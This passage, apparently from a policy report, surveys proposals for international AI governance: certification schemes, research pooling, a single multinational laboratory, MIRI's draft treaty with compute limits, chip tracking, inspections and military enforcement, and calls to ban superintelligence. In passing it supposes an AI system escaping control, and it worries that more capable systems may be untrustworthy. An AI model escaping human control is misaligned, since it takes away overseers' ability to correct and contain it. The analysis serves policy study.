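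The record of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is mixed. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, points out that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 despite the ban. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

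Erath also mentions a general view that chemical weapons have little military use, which may be the most important condition for the comparison. Governments can more easily give up a weapon they don't much want, but they expect AI to make them richer and stronger. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. On that view superintelligence is like nerve gas, dangerous to everyone and not worth having, but a government that expects to control it will see it as more like the atomic bomb, which governments wanted despite the danger.

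A ban may also have no inspectors to verify compliance. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification were difficult for chemical weapons and failed for biological weapons. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

More modestly, governments could agree to warn one another about AI emergencies, as they do in public health and nuclear safety. The World Health Organization can declare an international emergency, and a convention adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A similar AI agreement could require a government to tell others if a dangerous model is stolen or a system escapes control. The agreement would not need to define AGI. However, governments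 might hide embarrassing failures, as the Soviet Union did at first after Chernobyl.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country's regulator applies ICAO safety standards and publishes the results. Other countries impose the penalties. According to Trager and colleagues, the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign crews' licences only if they meet those standards. Weak regulators can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training there.

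Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would work in much the same way. Like the UN agency in the Delphi study, it would certify countries and leave the licensing to national regulators, but trade penalties would be central to the scheme. In one version, a certified country would have to license:

- models above a set amount of training compute, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in a training run
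- companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute
- data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

Suppose a country called Arvenia has such a law, but its regulator has three employees and has never visited a data centre. Events might go like this:

1. IAIO auditors report that the law is adequate but that nobody enforces it. They give Arvenia a deadline and offer help. Arvenia could also ask the IAIO to monitor its companies on its behalf.
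2. Arvenia misses the deadline, and the IAIO withdraws its certificate.
3. Participating countries stop importing Arvenian AI products. They also stop importing goods whose makers used Arvenian AI, so a German carmaker with an Arvenian design tool has to replace it to keep selling abroad.
4. The same countries refuse to export advanced chips to Arvenia. Its data centres keep the chips they have but cannot easily expand.
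5. Arvenia hires inspectors, passes a new audit and regains its access to markets and chips.

Whether an import ban would persuade a country to regulate its AI properly depends on which countries take part. Suppose a fictional country, Arvenia, earns $10 billion a year from exports that involve its AI, and proper regulation would cost it $2 billion a year. If participating countries buy 80% of those exports, the ban costs Arvenia $8 billion a year, and complying is much cheaper. If they buy only 15%, the ban costs $1.5 billion, and Arvenia might prefer to accept it. The break-even point is 20%. Losing access to chips would make refusing more expensive, unless Arvenia could buy them from a country outside the scheme. The International AI Organization (IAIO) could therefore put heavy pressure on a medium-sized country if the United States, China and the EU all belonged. It could put far less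 pressure on the United States or China, which have large home markets and their own chip companies.

Governments often dislike imposing sanctions because each would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would address this by making trade bans against uncertified countries a condition of certification. A government that wanted to spare an uncertified country would then have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate. But this stronger version of the scheme might collapse if a few of the largest markets left.

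Some evidence supports tying rules to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that agreements enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. However, trade treaties may succeed because governments already want trade, so the finding doesn't show that a trade penalty would make a safety treaty work if governments didn't want it.

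AI is also harder to stop at a border than an airliner. An Arvenian developer could put its model's weights online, and a customs officer can't tell which model helped design an imported chair. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software would need new kinds of export control. Their scheme excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so Arvenia could avoid its rules by moving its best project into the defence ministry.

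Setting the standards could spread dangerous knowledge. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO would need to lower its threshold, but telling the IAIO about the discovery might reveal it to rivals. Trager and colleagues expect leading states to withhold some of this information. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, which would benefit from a scheme that keeps international inspectors out of its offices. Keeping inspectors out should also make the scheme easier for the American government to accept.

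### Assessing research without regulating it

The IPCC does no research of its own and has no power over emissions. For a recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues. Government representatives then review key documents line by line with the scientists, and any change has to agree with the underlying scientific report. Approving the text makes it hard for governments to dismiss the findings later. Governments have accepted the IPCC's findings for decades, but global emissions have kept rising.

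In 2018, France and Canada planned an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser arrangement. Ho and colleagues later proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC, and the UN created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025.

A panel of this kind is probably the easiest of the four institutions to create, because governments give up very little by joining. But it would have less evidence to work with than the IPCC. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who note that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, and that technology companies restrict access to their data. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. AI also changes faster than the climate. Kemp and others suggested a full assessment every three years, with quick reports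 on special issues. On that schedule, only one or two full assessments would have appeared between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Pooling research

CERN lets countries share machines that few could afford alone, including the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Its convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public.

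Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" would keep this openness. LAION, an open-source AI group, wanted the United States and its allies to set up a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Ho and colleagues propose a narrower AI Safety Project, with its own computing power and access to companies' models. They worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they may be most useful, so they suggest joint appointments.

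Companies would also hesitate to give outsiders a model that they could copy. Some of the work could avoid this problem, because researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities without access to its weights, and may be able to study how models work by using older ones. CERN never had to solve this problem because companies were not competing to sell what it discovered.

### A single laboratory with exclusive rights

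*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, make cloud companies block such runs, and refuse to export advanced chips to countries that stayed out or cheated.

MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe systems about as capable as GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific tools, for example in medicine, and all members would share the benefits. For security, the laboratory would have no internet connection, and staff who broke their confidentiality agreements could go to prison.

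This secrecy is the opposite of CERN's practice. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. MAGIC would face a similar difficulty, because the leading country would have to give up the most and its rivals would have to believe it had done so.

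Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a case in which 130,000 people kept a secret. It is a poor example because Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, closely copied an American design.

The compute limit would also need frequent revision. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it as training methods improved, but each reduction would bring more people under the ban. At the time, the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. After several reductions, inspectors would have to monitor many more organisations. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan, although it suggests that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums.

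### The fear of concentrated power

If MAGIC succeeded, one organisation would control the world's most powerful technology, and the law would forbid anyone to compete with it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whose critique Maas and Villalobos summarise, objects that such centralised control would favour the leading AI companies and criminals willing to steal a model, with illiberal effects. If only one laboratory has the best system, anyone who steals it can attack people who have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

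Supporters of decentralised development, such as Ben Goertzel, prefer to have many developers, so that none could dominate and others could catch a mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would make it somewhat less secure.

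One reply is that power over AI is already concentrated. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes MAGIC, presents the institution as a way to replace a race between corporations with democratic oversight. That would be an improvement if members could hold the laboratory to account. But the scheme would need China to join, and a body in which the Chinese and American governments had the most influence would not obviously be democratic. MAGIC would also have no competitors, so people could not leave it for another organisation as they can leave a company.

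The more serious reply is that accidents and misuse become more likely as more organisations have very dangerous systems. If each such organisation independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 26% with 30 organisations and about 63% with 100. These figures assume that other developers can't use their own systems to prevent the harm, as supporters of decentralisation expect them to. They also leave out harm that a single owner might cause on purpose. The disagreement therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers and whether anyone could restrain a monopoly.

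Trager and colleagues describe several voting rules that an international AI body could use, including the IAEA's practice of reserving board seats for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic members. Equal votes might make an AI body fairer, but powerful states may refuse to join unless they get extra influence. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of both governments and AI companies, slow the pace of development. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for everyone, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

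Governments could also divide authority among several bodies. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts such an arrangement, with different institutions doing different jobs. No single body could then control everything, but a dangerous project might fall outside the authority of them all.

Miotti has since put more weight on prohibition. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) called for a ban as head of the campaign group ControlAI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another "warning shot". Under a complete ban nobody would own a superintelligence, but inspectors would still need access to the world's largest data centres to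 enforce it.

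## Draft treaties to limit or halt the development of superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty against superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher had already recommended a coordinated halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each and precedents mostly from arms control. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and expect governments to rewrite the text, but the numbers are still the most useful part because anyone can work out what they would allow.

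### What the draft would forbid

Article I commits each party not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article presumes that anybody who trains AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Officials then only have to count the calculations used in training and can avoid arguments about what intelligence is.

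Article IV sets these limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because the weights of many are public and no government could recall every copy. The agreement's technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

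A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, let officials examine its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training run in writing. An American company would therefore have to show its methods to Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information might leak under the agreement and that the United States would give up its lead.

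### How long the limits would hold

The draft lets people own up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, without registering them. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they do useful work 40% of the time, 16 of them perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and useful work 50% of the time, and get 7.3 days and two years. On either set of assumptions, a cluster small enough to go unregistered is too slow to be a good way to break the main ban.

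An unregistered cluster of sixteen chips is a much better way to break the ban on further training. Somebody could download a powerful model and train it to the legal limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months on the slower assumption, or 73 days on the faster one. Scher and colleagues suggest that the registration limit might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double the time.

Better training methods would weaken all the limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. A newer estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about sixfold. If such progress continued under the agreement, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do the work of a much larger run at the time of signing:

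| Years after signing | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A legal run would be as effective as one of 10²⁶ operations after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate.

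Governments could lower the limits to compensate, but not for long. After three years at the sixfold rate, the ban would have to start at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the level below which the draft now leaves developers alone. The limit on unregistered hardware would fall from 16 H100s to about a fourteenth of one. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it were possible, which is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

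### Finding the chips and watching them

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be controlled. That means stopping people from acquiring chips outside the control system, detecting any they have acquired, and preventing misuse of the chips inside it. Articles V to VII of the MIRI draft cover all three measures.

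Article V gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. An appendix, however, gives the smallest clusters until the second year. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Article VI puts inspectors in chip factories and halts production wherever they cannot track the output. This is feasible because the industry is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan's disputed status would make it hard for the island to sign, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

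How dangerous a hidden cluster would be depends on its size. The times below use the faster of the two assumptions:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |

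The middle of the table is the most worrying part because any government that wanted to cheat could afford a thousand H100s, which would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million of them into China. But the ban begins at only 10²⁴ FLOP. The same thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, so a small secret project would struggle to match the models of 2026 unless it also had better methods.

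Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of a large data centre. To find smaller ones, the draft relies on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers. Parties to the treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum. It seems reasonable to expect more whistleblowers than usual, because governments would probably sign such an agreement only if many people already feared superintelligence.

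Article VII covers how declared chips are used. Inspectors would install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

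*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that several other proposals depend on chip features that don't yet exist at the standard a government would need, such as built-in meters of training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and would use human inspectors until then.

Their bigger problem is that running a finished model is no longer clearly harmless. The draft permits it because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up research towards superintelligence. By late 2026, AI was doing part of the work of building its successors at Anthropic. An inspector might correctly report that a data centre was only running an approved model while that model was doing banned research. Scher and colleagues anticipated this and wrote that governments would then need more invasive controls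 on the use of models as well as their training. But when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the paper in conference proceedings in July, they still claimed in the abstract that the proposal would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", which had become harder to defend.

### Restricting research

Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered computers. An international office would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted. Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their job changes, and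 place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Many scientists would object to this degree of surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that research bans are "normally a bad idea" but argue that this one would affect few people. The contributor lists for six leading models total 2,708 names, and they estimate that the top companies employ around 5,000 researchers in all, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also cite two precedents: American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and biologists agreed among themselves in 1975 to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

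The small numbers make the surveillance more practical, but it is still unclear where research on particular uses ends. A team might find a more efficient way to train a model that reads X-rays, and the same method might work for a chatbot. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether the team could publish the method.

AI agents also make it harder to verify a treaty by tracking researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists three factors that a verification scheme must take into account, among others: the likely automation of research, the current scarcity of human experts, and the compute needed to test ideas. Tracking 5,000 people would achieve little if software did most of their work. But the software also needs chips, so monitoring data centres would have to make up for what interviews missed.

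Some critics fear that registers of chips and researchers would help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The comparison is fair only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence and be able to control it. Anyone who doubts this would conclude that the draft treaty introduces some surveillance to prevent a tyranny that is only speculative.

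### Who would decide

Article III creates a coalition with an Executive Council, whose first and perhaps only members would be the United States and China. The technical body's director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Under Article XIII, the technical body would also test models from approved training runs to see how capable models trained with a given amount of compute have become. Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement by consensus and schedules a review conference every three years. Countries outside the council could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

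Article X allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the whole council must consent to each inspection, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries use their own intelligence services to check compliance, with full access to the technical body's information.

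*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Each has one vote, and a majority can order an inspection. This would make inspections much more credible, but the two leading AI powers, the US and China, would have to accept that other countries could outvote them. The US–China council is easier for them to accept because it cannot force an inspection on either country.

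### Enforcement by force, with or without a treaty

Article XII is the most controversial part of the draft. If there is credible evidence that any state, including one that never signed the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, a party may take "protective actions" against it, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. The party should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. If it does act, it must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate.

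Such attacks could start a war, especially between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and that written rules would make misuse less likely. They base the right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to cases in which an armed attack occurs, and many governments reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent. The review of each strike is also weak because the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

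Another difficulty is the short time available to respond to a violation. A country that expelled its inspectors and started training on 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Article XI gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, which would leave the others about a week to decide on a response and carry it out. The draft permits faster action in an emergency, but a government would then have to decide whether to bomb another country on a few days' evidence.

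Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage can restrain states without a treaty. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, by cyberattack if possible and by physical attack if necessary. Each state knows this and so has reason not to seek dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It needs no inspectors or ratification, and states can rely on it even if they distrust each other completely.

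States would still have to agree, at least tacitly, on what would provoke an attack. AI companies improve their models every few months, and no single release clearly marks a bid for dominance. A threshold set too late in development would deter no one, while one set too early might start a war over an ordinary product. Attackers also need a target they can find and destroy. Giant data centres meet that condition, but if better methods made a dangerous project possible on a few thousand chips, a rival might not know where to strike.

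Like deterrence, the MIRI draft treaty depends on the threat of force. Its advantage is that a government with inspectors in its rival's data centres is less likely to mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues also want to stop development well before it becomes dangerous, whereas deterrence lets everyone continue up to a threshold that nobody has defined.

### How a halt would end

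Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They would lift it only under conditions such as years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Some AI developers hope that early AGI systems will do alignment research, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may not be trustworthy.

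*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any pause could last so long. If the world keeps making chips during a pause, a secret cheater needs less time each year to catch up with the frozen frontier, and the others have less time to respond. Monitoring must therefore keep improving, and eventually it costs more than a country gains by cooperating. In one worked example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both sides do matching safety research that each can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but even the longest is under three years. Article VI of the MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by letting the council cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

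Under Article XV, a country may leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must destroy its larger AI clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to a custodian that the council approves. Read literally, this would require the United States to surrender, under Chinese supervision, the hardware it presumably wanted to use after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

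Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would make leaving easier by requiring only four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory that saw an outsider start building one could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice periods differ because Finke worries that countries won't sign, or will cheat, if they feel trapped, while Scher and colleagues worry about what a country will do after it leaves.

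Finke also looked at earlier treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified when the whole treaty should end. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the actual danger, but governments might resent its power over them. Finke recommends combining the two by setting a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development. This seems more realistic than asking negotiators to define safe superintelligence before they sign, although the organisation might still have no answer when the period ends.

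### Whether the benefits justify the cost

Under a halt, the world would lose the benefits that more capable AI might have brought to medicine, science and incomes. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because existing models and specialised AI would remain available, and because they think "even a 10% chance" of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. The median LEAP expert put the chance of even a lesser catastrophe by 2050 below 10%, whether AI progress was slow or rapid.

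A much smaller risk of extinction could still justify a very large sacrifice. But a treaty would reduce the risk only to the extent that it worked, and it would create other risks, including war over enforcement. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a similar gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but "far less fully" that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now.

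One alternative is to build defences and adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time.

### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) preceded MIRI's draft and also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. National regulation starts at 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can reach in less than two days. The treaty is shorter than MIRI's and in some ways stricter. It forbids countries to possess or use systems above the cap as well as to build them, so it would outlaw dozens of models that people use today. It also bans all human-level AI, military and civilian, until a new agency finds compelling evidence that people can build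 it safely.

The treaty is much vaguer on enforcement. Countries would report their own large stocks of chips and negotiate in good faith over inspections and the agency itself. The treaty would enter into force once any two countries had ratified it, so it could take effect without binding any country capable of developing superintelligence. The MIRI draft starts with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China.

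Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these and other proposals before writing their own. One of the proposals they reviewed, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds than national rules, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold for companies in a 2023 US executive order. According to Kaplan, that threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

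One proposal is a conditional treaty. National AI safety institutes would set and revise a threshold above which developers could continue only while their models passed audits. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the project. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian systems, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

| Draft | Rules start at | Ban | Who could go further |
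|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody, unless the agency lifts the ban |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A joint laboratory, up to the ban |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Set by safety institutes | Only after a failed audit | Developers that pass |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved specialised projects |

Governments should find a conditional treaty easier to sign than a halt, because they would lose much less if AI turned out to be safe. Such a treaty depends on its audits, however, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own warning that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably harmless, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology perfectly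 and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Companies would have good grounds to dispute a pause based on such a result.

The institutes would also have to trust one another, because each might be able to examine only its own country's models in depth. The United States would then have to accept China's assessment of Chinese models, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out on-site inspections to reduce distrust. Scher and colleagues would answer that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since an audit may come too late. Scholefield and colleagues also propose audits during training, which would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

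### Calls for a ban

The campaign for prohibition has attracted far more people than the draft treaties have. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In Finke's terms, these are conditions for ending a treaty, and both would be hard to verify. The statement did not specify who would measure the consensus or how much public support was enough.

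By September 2026, legislators had taken up the idea of banning superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Later that month, American lawmakers presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years and would make it American policy to seek international agreements.

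The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The second part resembles MIRI's definition. The first describes what most people call AGI and, read broadly, might already cover the best models of 2026. A treaty based on the bill's definition would ban much more than one based on MIRI's, even though both would ban "superintelligence".

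World leaders also discussed the race to superintelligence at the UN that month. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions, given the urgency. No government backs any of the drafts, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist. They suggest reaching an agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to launch AI cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure and would begin to track chips. They would then warn each other of large training runs, and finally negotiate a ban and jointly test ways of verifying it.

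MIRI argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis. If so, having the chip registers and inspection methods ready would help, and governments that reject a ban could still find them useful. But a staged approach takes time, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the less compute a dangerous system needs, the more people can build one and the harder any agreement becomes to enforce.

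## Expert reports and open letters addressed to the UN General Assembly

Supporters of an AGI treaty still need a government to propose one. Jerome Glenn and the Millennium Project have looked for a sponsor through the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. Their most prominent attempt was a report by nine experts, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in May 2025.

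### Who issued the warning

NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* attributed the report to the United Nations. Radiance News' *UN Sounds Alarm as AI Nears Human-Like Intelligence* (2025) credited "the UN's top leadership". All three also named the body behind the report, the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), which has no authority to speak for the UN.

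In 2009, the UN ambassadors of Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine asked the Assembly to make the Council of Presidents, a group of former Assembly presidents, an observer, which would have let it attend sessions but not vote. *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (St. Aimee, Al Nafisee and Sergeyev, 2009) described the Council as a think tank founded in 1997. Some delegations replied that the Council did not qualify because it was not an intergovernmental organisation (United Nations, *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents*). The sponsors withdrew the proposal. In April 2025 the former presidents were still hoping for observer status.

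The *Bratislava Declaration* (2025) of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) welcomes an interim version of the AGI report and asks the experts to finish it, but does not endorse any particular proposal. This takes up one paragraph, among others on Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan. The declaration has a UN masthead and document number only because Slovakia, which hosted the meeting, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it.

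The Millennium Project added to the confusion by calling the group "the UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel" in an account of its lobbying in New York (2025) and referring to "UN-level reports" in its *Open Letter calling for an urgent UN Special Session on AGI* (2026). Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* was more accurate when it called the Council a nonprofit. The warning had the support of some experienced diplomats who had left office, but not that of governments or the Secretary-General, at least one of which a warning from the UN itself would have had.

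### How the panel worked

Glenn chaired the panel. The other members were:

- Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report
- Stuart Russell of Berkeley
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance
- Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and early investor in DeepMind
- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI safety institute
- Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
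- Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's representative on AI ethics at UNESCO
- José Jaime Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute

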